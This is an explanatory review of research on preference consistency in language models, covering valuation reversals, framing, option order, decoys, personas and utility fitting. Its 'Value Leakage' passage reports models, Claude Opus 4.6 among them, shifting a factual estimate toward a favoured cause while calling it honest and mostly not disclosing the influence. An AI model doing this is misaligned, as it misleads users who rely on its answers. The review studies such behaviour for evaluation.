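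The path test's disagreements were generally smaller, but breaking a comparison into more steps made them larger. In a separate check on four paths, the researchers divided a change in either an apartment's floor area or a flight's travel time into more, smaller steps. GPT-OSS's average error grew from 8% of the listed price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, and Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 6% to 17%. Small errors in the same direction would add up in this way, but four paths are too few to establish a general rule.

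### Flights, apartments and hotels

No set of item values fitted any model's answers across all the goods and user descriptions. Each model had nine tests, one per description, and after correction for multiple tests, five models failed all nine and Qwen failed four. The fit allowed items to take any values, so the failures do not come from an assumption about how much an extra star or a shorter commute should be worth.

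The remaining error, which Ford and colleagues call lack of fit, was much larger for hotels. In the table below, the second and third columns give the range across the six models, and the last two pool their results from the valuation test.

| | Lack of fit | Lack of fit as a share of price | Supported reversals | Disagreements clearly above 25% of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | $8–18 | 2.1–5.0% | 12 of 108 | 6 of 108 |
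| Apartments (monthly rent) | $38–142 | 1.6–6.1% | 6 of 108 | 3 of 108 |
| Hotels (per night) | $104–247 | 18.9–44.9% | 1 of 72 | 37 of 72 |

Hotels had by far the largest disagreements relative to price but only one supported reversal, probably because the hotel offers were far apart. The rooms had half a star, 2.8 stars or five stars, and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. If one offer is better by several hundred dollars, an error of $150 doesn't change which ranks first, whereas a much smaller error can reverse the order of two similar flights.

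The hotel values fit the answers worse than the flight values did, partly because of the design. For each description, the researchers fitted 19 flight values to 38 average answers, but only three hotel values to 23 answers, and a fit with more adjustable values can match the answers more closely. If errors were scattered at random, this difference would make the lack of fit for hotels about 1.3 times that for flights. With lack of fit measured as a share of price, the actual ratio was between four and nine for every model.

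### Could a sensible buyer fail the valuation test?

Ford and colleagues assume quasi-linear utility, which leaves out budget limits. A buyer with stable preferences can fail the valuation test if they cannot afford what an item is worth to them.

Say a traveller can spend at most $500. Room A is worth $500 to them and costs $200, while Room B is worth $600 and costs $250. Comparing the offers directly, they prefer B, because it gives a benefit of $350 and A gives $300. But if a valuation test asks for the most they can pay for each room, the answer is $500 for both. Subtracting the listed prices gives $300 for A and $250 for B, so the test would record a reversal although the traveller's preferences never changed.

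One of the apartment descriptions mentions a reasonable rental budget, so a model could have applied a spending limit. This is a less obvious explanation for the flight reversals, since the flight descriptions set no such limit. Either way, software that treats a stated maximum payment as the item's value would pick room A for a traveller who prefers B.

### Why the gamble figures are so much higher

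The gamble experiment found inconsistency rates of 31% to 48%, while Ford and colleagues found supported reversals in 2% to 12.5% of valuation comparisons. The choice of models cannot explain all of this difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.5.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. A model with no preferences would have a high inconsistency rate but would almost never produce a supported reversal. The gamble experiment's rate also includes cases where a model chooses one option consistently but does not consistently price either one higher, which are not reversals under Ford and colleagues' definition or the one used here. The two sets of percentages are therefore not on the same scale.

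The items also differed. The gambles were designed to produce reversals, with one offering a better chance of winning, the other a larger payoff, and both similar average values. Models' choices are especially easy to sway in such cases. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure sum, 28% when the two were worth the same, and 3% when the gamble was worth less. Six of the seven models tested with the standard prompts usually took the sure sum in ties. A different experimental condition raised the share of gambles that one of these six, GPT-5 nano, took in ties from 14% to 44%, but hardly changed its choices when one option was worth more.

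Outside gambling, too, models contradict themselves more often when the options are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the texts in the opposite order. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict both times in 66% of cases for the quarter of pairs that teachers had rated closest in difficulty, and in 96% for the quarter rated furthest apart. A study of close pairs will therefore find many more contradictions than one of clear-cut pairs, even with the same model.

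The answer format may also matter. The gamble experiment compared a choice with a price, while both of Ford and colleagues' questions asked for a dollar amount. O'Donoghue and colleagues would classify both questions as valuation tasks, because each asks for the number that makes two options equally good. If asking about money draws attention to monetary features, it should do so in both questions, so the answers should differ less. Ford and colleagues did not include a plain choice between two offers, so their study can't show whether a choice would have produced more reversals.

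A mismatch between choosing and scoring also appears where no money is involved. *TrustJudge* (2025) examined models that grade other models' answers, either by giving each answer a score or by picking the better of two. The answer with the lower score sometimes won the direct comparison.

The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell from them how much each difference contributed. A new study could help separate the effects by presenting the same flights to the same models as choices, as price adjustments and as separate valuations. It could include some flights that are nearly tied and some that are not, and use one definition of a reversal throughout.

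### Consistent answers can still be wrong for the user

Neither study compared a model's valuations with a person's. In the gamble experiment, the model wasn't representing a user. Ford and colleagues wrote the user descriptions themselves, so there was no real user to confirm which hotel room they would have preferred. If a user's preferences fit the quasi-linear model and the two methods disagree, at least one method is wrong about that user, and both may be.

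A model could give the same valuation under every method and still be wrong. In *PriceBench*, the implied value of one extra point on a hotel's review score, at a nightly rate of $250, was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. At most one of these figures could be right for any given traveller. The models that responded to the hotels' features also valued quality above the range that earlier research had found for people booking hotels.

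Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds*, describes research in which simulated customers stated what they would pay for four products. Their average was about 86% above the human figure for a chocolate product but only about 3% above it for a glass bottle. Even for the bottle, the spread of answers differed enough from the human spread to change the modelled pricing outcome. Results were more encouraging in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), where GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and its valuations of several features of a life were similar to those inferred from people.

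Ford and colleagues suggest putting their questions to the people whose preferences the model is meant to represent. The answers would show whether separate valuations or direct comparisons come closer to what those people want, and whether the models contradict themselves more than people do. A human assistant asked for the same dollar figures might fail the same tests.

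## Do rankings survive a change of wording, order or role?

A ranking can also change when every prompt asks for the same kind of answer. In most of the experiments below, the model chooses between two options. The researchers vary the wording, the order of the options, the other options available, the setting, or the person the model acts for. Some changes reverse the ranking. Others only make the model more or less decisive, and a few give it a good reason to choose differently.

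### One vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a voting problem with lives at stake. Everyone chooses A or B, and those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if too few others do the same. One prompt describes the risk to the individual: you will survive if you choose A, but you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same. The other describes the outcome for the group: if most people choose A, the B voters die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with no memory between calls.

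The models chose B in 4.3% of calls under the individual wording and 68.8% under the group wording. In eight of the 11 model families, B went from a small minority of responses to a majority. All 210 usable answers from the Claude models to the individual wording were A, and all 200 to the group wording were B. For the DeepSeek models, B rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance.

These are true reversals if the two prompts describe the same problem. Wang and Zhang checked that, for any split of the votes, each voter's fate is the same under both prompts, apart from small ambiguities such as an exact tie. But the only reason to choose B is to protect other people who might choose it, so a sensible voter has to guess what others will do. If the others read the same prompt, a sentence about everyone surviving gives the voter a reason to expect more votes for B. The wording therefore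 carries some information that it wouldn't carry in a choice between two hotel rooms.

Responses that included visible reasoning changed much less. B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% among these responses and from 5.4% to 81.1% among the rest. The two groups come from different sets of models, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

### Lives saved and lives lost

A better-known test uses a choice whose outcome doesn't depend on what other people do. Suppose 600 people are at risk. In the gain wording, a safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss wording describes the same programmes by how many people die, so the safe one lets 400 people die for certain. People tend to choose the safe programme under the gain wording and the risky one under the loss wording.

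In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models without reasoning on this problem and three like it, about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. They shuffled the position of the safe option. In some conditions, the model could first read up to four information cards about matters such as cost and timing. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option.

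| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gain wording, four cards | Loss wording, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 99% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 100% | 34% |

Without cards, four of the six models reversed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less decisive but still usually chose the safe option. These figures pool all four problems, so a model could have reversed on one problem and not on another.

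With four cards, only GPT-4o-mini reversed. The original options were close, and in two of the problems they had the same average outcome. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so the models had a reason to prefer the safe option whatever the wording. The smaller effect fits the idea that wording matters most when the options are nearly tied, though the prompts with cards also had a different format. Reasoning may also matter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording but reasoning models were not.

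Models rarely reversed their advice outright when they didn't have to take a side. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 scenarios about medical treatments, investments, careers and legal claims. Each prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, or the matching 40% chance of not getting it. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

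The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 42 of 6,644 cases (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the calls on three of the models, the two wordings still disagreed much more often than repeats of the same wording did. The wording therefore has a real effect, but it mostly changes the strength of the recommendation. If the models had been forced to choose yes or no, some of the changes involving "uncertain" might have been reversals.

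Wording also has limited influence on some consumer preferences. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open-weight models generate preferences for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The results depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt, and changes in order and temperature had little effect.

### Which option comes first

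The order of two options often decides the answer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed choices between texts written by people and by models, with each pair shown in both orders. Across 27 runs, reversing the order changed which text was chosen in 8% to 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%.

Even a fairly stable system can be sensitive to the order of the options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Repeating a request changed the winner in 1.4% of cases, but swapping the options changed it in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Jev leaned towards the second option in one of these studies and had almost no average lean in the other, so a fixed correction for position would not work.

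Order effects may arise because a model chooses by position when it has no strong preference. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study of GPT-5.1, interprets them this way and averages over both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation, since position mattered mostly when two options were close in value.

But position bias can outweigh real differences between the options. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* estimated how much price, position and room features affected a model's choice between hotel rooms. Dividing the effect of position by the effect of price gives the monetary value of being listed first. For Llama 3.3 70B, being listed first was worth as much as a discount of HK$660 to HK$960 a night (about $85 to $125), on rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was worth HK$100 to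 HK$150. GPT-4o showed no clear position bias in one run and favoured the second room in the other, by the equivalent of about HK$130.

Telling a model to ignore position may do little. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this on shopping agents choosing from a page of products. For GPT-4.1, moving a product from the baseline slot to the first slot multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 7.5. An instruction to ignore position lowered this only to about 7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction lowered the multiplier from about 2.9 to about 2.1.

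Averaging over both orders can make a clear preference look weak. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own product descriptions 83% of the time when its answer was the same in both orders, but 63% of the time across all its answers.

### Adding a third option

If a business prefers lead A to lead B, adding a worse lead C to the list shouldn't make it prefer B to A. Choice theorists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) sets out the strict form, in which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B must stay the same whatever else is on the list.

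The strict form can fail even when the model's underlying preferences have not changed. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, and someone adds a near-copy of A. If the copy takes half of A's share, A falls to 30% and B leads with 40%, although the model would still usually choose A if offered only A and B. A convincing test therefore needs a third option that does not split another option's share in this way.

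People violate the principle in well-known ways. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect, in which a decoy that is worse than A in every respect, but better than B in some respect, can move the choice from B to A. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the middle one more attractive.

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for PrefGraph, a software library that checks choices for consistency, illustrates both the method and the compromise effect. The experiment tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 50 cases across five kinds of office task, such as routing support tickets and screening job applicants. For each case and each of five system prompts, the model chose from ten menus of two actions and five menus of three.

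In one case, the applicant was a bootcamp graduate with five years of Python experience and no computer science degree. The model chose "phone screen" when the only other option was "hold", but chose "hold" when "auto-reject" was also an option. Adding a third option reversed the model's preference between the other two 37 times across 1,250 three-option menus, and 15 of these reversals came from job screening.

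Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the reversals. When the experimenters ran each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7, the model gave mixed answers on only 8 to 12% of menus, and job screening still produced 14 reversals. The reversals therefore look real, though uncommon. But the write-up doesn't mention shuffling the actions, so their position might have played a part. A new recruiter could also reasonably take the presence of "auto-reject" as a hint about how strict to be.

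Earlier experiments with decoys gave mixed results. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) found a consistent attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters, even after a warning about decoys. In one comparison in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), a decoy raised option A's share of choices from 15% to 38% in GPT-4o but lowered it from 34% to 14% in GPT-4o-mini. Both models still favoured option B, so the decoy changed the strength of their preference without reversing it.

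### General principles and particular cases

A model might endorse a principle in general and choose against it in a specific case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested this with 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and similar topics, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked ten paraphrases of each question, to reduce the influence of any one wording, and recorded how often the model favoured each principle. They then posed several detailed scenarios for each question and recorded how often the model's choice fitted the same principle.

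A deviation occurs when the most common principle in the scenarios differs from the one the model favoured in general. Gu and colleagues measured its size as the difference between the two shares. This difference averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

They also used a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model favours a principle with probability s in general and c in the scenarios, the divergence is

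c ln(c/s) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − s))

The divergence is large when the scenarios often produce answers that the general question almost never did, so it is a poor guide to reversals. If the share of answers favouring a principle falls from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.51, although the model never comes to favour the other principle. A fall from 70% to 30% is a full reversal but gives only 0.34. GPT-4.1 had a higher average divergence than Gemini, 0.70 against 0.42. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's reasoning, but it could simply mean that its general answers were closer to unanimous.

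The averages don't show how many questions produced a reversal, and some of the differences must be sampling error, because each general question had only ten paraphrases. Many scenarios added relevant facts. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one person to save five, and it steered a self-driving car away from five pedestrians and into one. When swerving would kill two people, it kept the car on course. A stricter view about harming bystanders could justify that change.

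GPT-4.1's choices in another pair of scenarios are harder to defend. Playing Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, it chose a very attractive partner earning $70,000 over an average-looking one earning $90,000. Playing Kate, who has the same looks and income, it chose the higher earner. Neither prompt described what Peter or Kate wanted, so the model apparently inferred their preferences from a stereotype. These choices are a preference reversal if a name should make no difference.

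Forced choices may exaggerate the gap between how models rank values in the abstract and what they choose in specific dilemmas. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values their choices favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in every abstract comparison, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Much of the apparent conflict came from comparisons where the model had no firm preference. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered many models' correlations to zero or below, because too few definite choices were left to rank the values.

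### The same question inside a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the question the same and varied the task around it. Five models chose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task.

For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature. A model can therefore pass the usual robustness checks and still choose differently when its task changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to task changes, with 33 significant changes in 60 comparisons, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15.

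In a second experiment, the models repeatedly chose between two outcomes from a set of 50, which included deaths prevented, money gained and changes to AI systems. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices to estimate a value for each outcome. The overall order was very similar from task to task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. Some of these moves reversed rankings on serious questions. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did not do this for any region when it had no task or was writing news or a Reddit post.

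The estimated values were less stable than the rankings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their values was about 2.5 times as large in one task as in another. The rate at which models traded money for human lives nearly doubled.

Some of these changes may not be mistakes. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may want the choice to suit Reddit's readers. Trhlik and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

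### Personas and past choices

In the games in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), changing the description of the agents' personas changed the outcomes even when the payoffs were fixed. When Qwen-32B agents could see the payoffs and had no personas, 88.6% of outcomes were the "Tragedy of the Commons". The effect of personas isn't clear evidence of a preference reversal, because each outcome depends on several agents and a persona may suggest goals beyond the payoffs.

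A persona can also describe the person the model is choosing for. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* told models to make all decisions for a user booking a hotel room in Hong Kong. The researchers combined six features and five prices into 480 rooms and paired these into 240 choices. They fitted a statistical model of how each feature and each extra dollar changed the log-odds of choosing a room.

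The ratio of these effects gives the willingness to pay. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harbour view raised the log-odds by about 6.18 and each extra Hong Kong dollar lowered them by about 0.0234, so the view was worth 6.18/0.0234, or about HK$264 a night.

The researchers then described the user as either a student travelling as cheaply as possible or a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company would pay for everything. The table shows the estimated value of access to the hotel's club, in Hong Kong dollars a night. In an earlier study of human guests, the figure was HK$437.

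| User description | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Student | −190 | 160 | No estimate |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

The direction of these changes is reasonable, since the prompts describe people with different budgets and goals. But no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so a value of HK$92,562 shows only that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices. The value is so large because it is calculated by dividing by that effect. A weak price effect makes some sense when the company is paying, but the resulting value would be useless as a bid.

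Examples of the user's past choices also changed the estimates. After three examples of the user picking the more expensive room, the value of club access rose to 6 to 10 times its original level. Three examples of picking the cheaper room generally lowered valuations. But a single clear example of a cheaper choice made GPT-4o value every feature except the minibar more highly, which is hard to explain as a sensible inference about the user's tastes.

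The method broke down completely in several cases:

- Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, so its choices contained no information about the rooms.
- Gemini always chose the cheapest room for the student. This is a clear rule, but it gives no estimate of what any feature is worth.
- When the business traveller had also chosen three expensive rooms in the past, Gemini favoured higher prices for their own sake. Dividing by a price effect with the wrong sign turned every desirable feature into something the user would supposedly pay to avoid.

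The wording of a feature also affected its value. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails cut the value of club access by about half. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Part of this change is a fair response to new facts, but the effect also gives hotels a reason to write longer descriptions.

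Two models given the same information about a user can act on different parts of it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave agents a person's written instructions and a record of that person's choices. When the two pointed to different options, Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. Following either the instructions or the record could be defended, because people's statements and choices don't always agree.

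## Is there a stable ranking underneath the answers?

The experiments so far are consistent with two views. The first is that a model has a stable ranking of outcomes, which can be recovered by swapping the options, repeating the question and averaging the answers to remove noise. The second is that each prompt produces its own ranking, so an average over prompts doesn't describe preferences that hold under other prompts. A stable ranking should predict the model's choices under a new prompt, whereas a ranking produced by the prompt should predict choices only under similar prompts.

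### Fitting a ranking to thousands of choices

The main evidence for a stable ranking comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers required 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $10 or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and pooled the answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as indifferent between the two outcomes.

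They then estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. In the method they used, called a Thurstonian model, the utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose the mean for a kayak is 0.8 higher than for $10, the mean for a horse is 0.5 higher than for a kayak, and every variance is 0.5. The language model should choose the kayak over $10 79% of the time, and the horse over the kayak 69% of the time. It should also choose the horse over $10 90% of the time, because the two differences add up to 1.3. If its answers don't come from a consistent ranking, that last prediction will often fail.

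Mazeika and colleagues tested such predictions on pairs they had left out of the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven recent models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and they predicted at least 88.9% in every case.

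Order effects don't rule out a stable ranking if, as the previous section suggested, models choose by position only when they have no strong preference. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports how often models picked the same position in both orders. They never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one option was better in every respect, but did in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off and 42% of those where the options were equally good.

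Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options, and placed the question after long software engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout. But Trhlik and colleagues point out that the surrounding text was unrelated to the choice, so the check can't show what happens when the choice is part of another task.

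Mazeika and colleagues also showed models one outcome at a time and used a simple formula to predict each outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. In larger models, these predictions explained choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Something related to the ranking is therefore present before the model has two options to compare. It might be the model's own evaluation or a representation of how people would rate the outcome.

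### Preferences that carry over into behaviour

Choosing a hypothetical good, such as a kayak, has no consequences for a model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers and added a consequence by making them carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer, mostly from Quora. In another, it picked which of two professional tasks to start. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

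The models had strong preferences and largely shared them. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of question types had a correlation of 0.79. Rankings of work tasks agreed less, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, but professional and scientific work generally ranked highest and real estate lowest. A third experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. When output lengths were matched across tasks, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors.

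Such agreement would be surprising if rankings were accidents of each model's reaction to a prompt, but the models could also share a reaction to the format, since all 20 saw the same choices in the same format and many learned from similar text. Wang and colleagues built the most popular type of question, which they call "leisure", by collecting what models wrote when free to write anything, then composing questions that would lead to similar answers. The models almost always preferred these questions to real ones. This could be a taste for abstract reflection, or a tendency to pick the question the model can most readily answer.

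A preference that appears under one prompt and predicts behaviour under a very different one would be better evidence for a stable ranking. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports several. The researchers asked models how much they favoured various human leisure activities. In a separate prompt, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to randomise.

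In another test, models estimated the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause. In one run, only an estimate of 40 million or less would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, described 48 million and then 41 million as its honest answer, and finally gave 36 million. Across the tests, models mostly didn't disclose the influence.

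The evidence is mixed on whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman used outcomes that models preferred as incentives for better work, but according to Wang and colleagues' summary, this had no reliable effect.

Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that models create every preference on the spot. But choosing between a good cause and a bad one is among the easiest comparisons, and most reversals involve much closer options. Betley and colleagues also say they don't assume a model pursues the same values in every context.

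### Rankings that follow the prompt

The best evidence for the second view comes from Trhlik and colleagues, who placed the same choices inside different writing tasks. The overall order of 50 outcomes barely changed, but many individual outcomes moved. Outcomes involving animal welfare, human life and the model's own preservation were the least stable, while world events, including extremes such as nuclear war, were the most stable.

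The results also undermine the idea that a bare question reveals the model's real ranking. Rankings from the bare question differed from the others more than rankings from any task except the Reddit post. Without a task, the models also hedged more in their reasoning, which read like a formal essay. The bare question may therefore be just another situation, in which case averaging over many wordings of it recovers the ranking for that situation, which may be rare in actual use.

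Sometimes a preference seems to depend more on the prompt than on the options. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared many prompts for choosing between names, cities or numbers, and found that the prompt could activate or suppress each preference. A prompt that made models favour the first name offered was also likely to make them favour the first city.

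Even a model's preference for itself can depend on the identity stated in the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference score for Gemini was 0.98 when the prompt stated its true identity and 0.43, slightly below neutral, when the prompt stated a false one. The stable element might be a rule such as "favour whatever I am", with the identity taken from the prompt.

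### Why consistent answers can still reverse

Most of the evidence for a stable ranking comes from questions in a single format, while most of the evidence against it comes from comparing formats or tasks. Both results can be right, because a model's rankings can be transitive (free of cycles) under each of two prompts and still reverse between them.

Suppose a model ranks three sales leads A, B, C when recommending which to call, and C, B, A when pricing them. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit all the recommendations, and utilities of 1, 2 and 3 fit all the prices. Predicting left-out recommendations from the others would work every time without revealing the reversal. Averaging the two sets of utilities would be even more misleading, because each lead would get a 2 and the model would look indifferent between leads it ranks decisively under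 both prompts.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports choices that changed greatly with the prompt but stayed fairly orderly. A small Qwen3 model chose between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning on and no emotional prompt, it followed average winnings closely. When the prompt told it to simulate mild fear, it never gambled, and when the prompt described anger, it sometimes gambled even though the sure sum was worth more. Yet the emotional prompts only modestly reduced its scores on tests of rational choice, which included transitivity. An instruction to act afraid is a reason to choose cautiously, so this isn't strictly a preference reversal, but it shows that a transitivity score is a poor measure of a prompt's effect.

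A high correlation between two rankings can hide reversals too. If we swap the first and second outcomes in a list of 50, then the third and fourth, and so on to the end, every outcome moves and 25 pairs reverse, but the rank correlation between the old and new lists is still 0.998. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, where the average correlation was 0.96, outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places between two tasks. A shift of that size matters much more when comparing outcomes ranked close together than when comparing a cured disease with a small debt.

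These results suggest a position between the two views. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that models have an intrinsic value system, but that its expression depends on the model's prior tendencies, environment and cognition. The way a model turns prompts into rankings would then stay fixed, even when the rankings change. Someone who understood that process could predict the reversals, but would still have to choose among several valuations.

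A model could have a single underlying ranking that the prompt's wording sometimes overrides. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes a method that pushes a model's internal activity towards fixed value directions and suppresses the parts that respond to framing. The method consistently reduced the number of decisions that changed with the framing. This would make sense if the model already had stable values, but the method might instead be installing them.

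### Does coherence grow with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, and Wang and colleagues largely agree. In their question experiment, cycles became rarer as scores on a general capability index rose, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. Some weak models had a strong position bias, which can create cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the trend was no longer significant in a rank-based test. For work tasks, the same exclusion weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

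Larger models did not clearly do better on a stricter test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) start from an objection by philosophers that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real question is whether the values extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. Models compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair. For each outcome and comparison statement, a model passed if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

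The average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. The models could identify the better version of an outcome, since they chose it about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Their choices generally moved in the right direction, but a single dip among the seven rates counts as a failure, so near-ties could explain some of the failures.

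Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model had the highest pass rate, whether reasoning was on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the pass rate from 25% to 58% for the smallest model, from 54% to 74% for the middle one and from 41% to 59% for the largest. But it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 80% to 71%.

Reasoning made a larger difference in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The researchers correlated each set of choices with those of an imaginary agent who always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. Conversational models were also more sensitive than reasoning models to the order of the options, as they were to the gain-and-loss wording discussed in the previous section. They were even more sensitive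 to that wording than people were.

The conversational models also changed their choices sharply when the prompt replaced stated probabilities with a list of 20 past results. The list doesn't give exactly the same information as a stated probability, which could justify some change, but the reasoning models changed their choices much less. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of this difference between the two groups.

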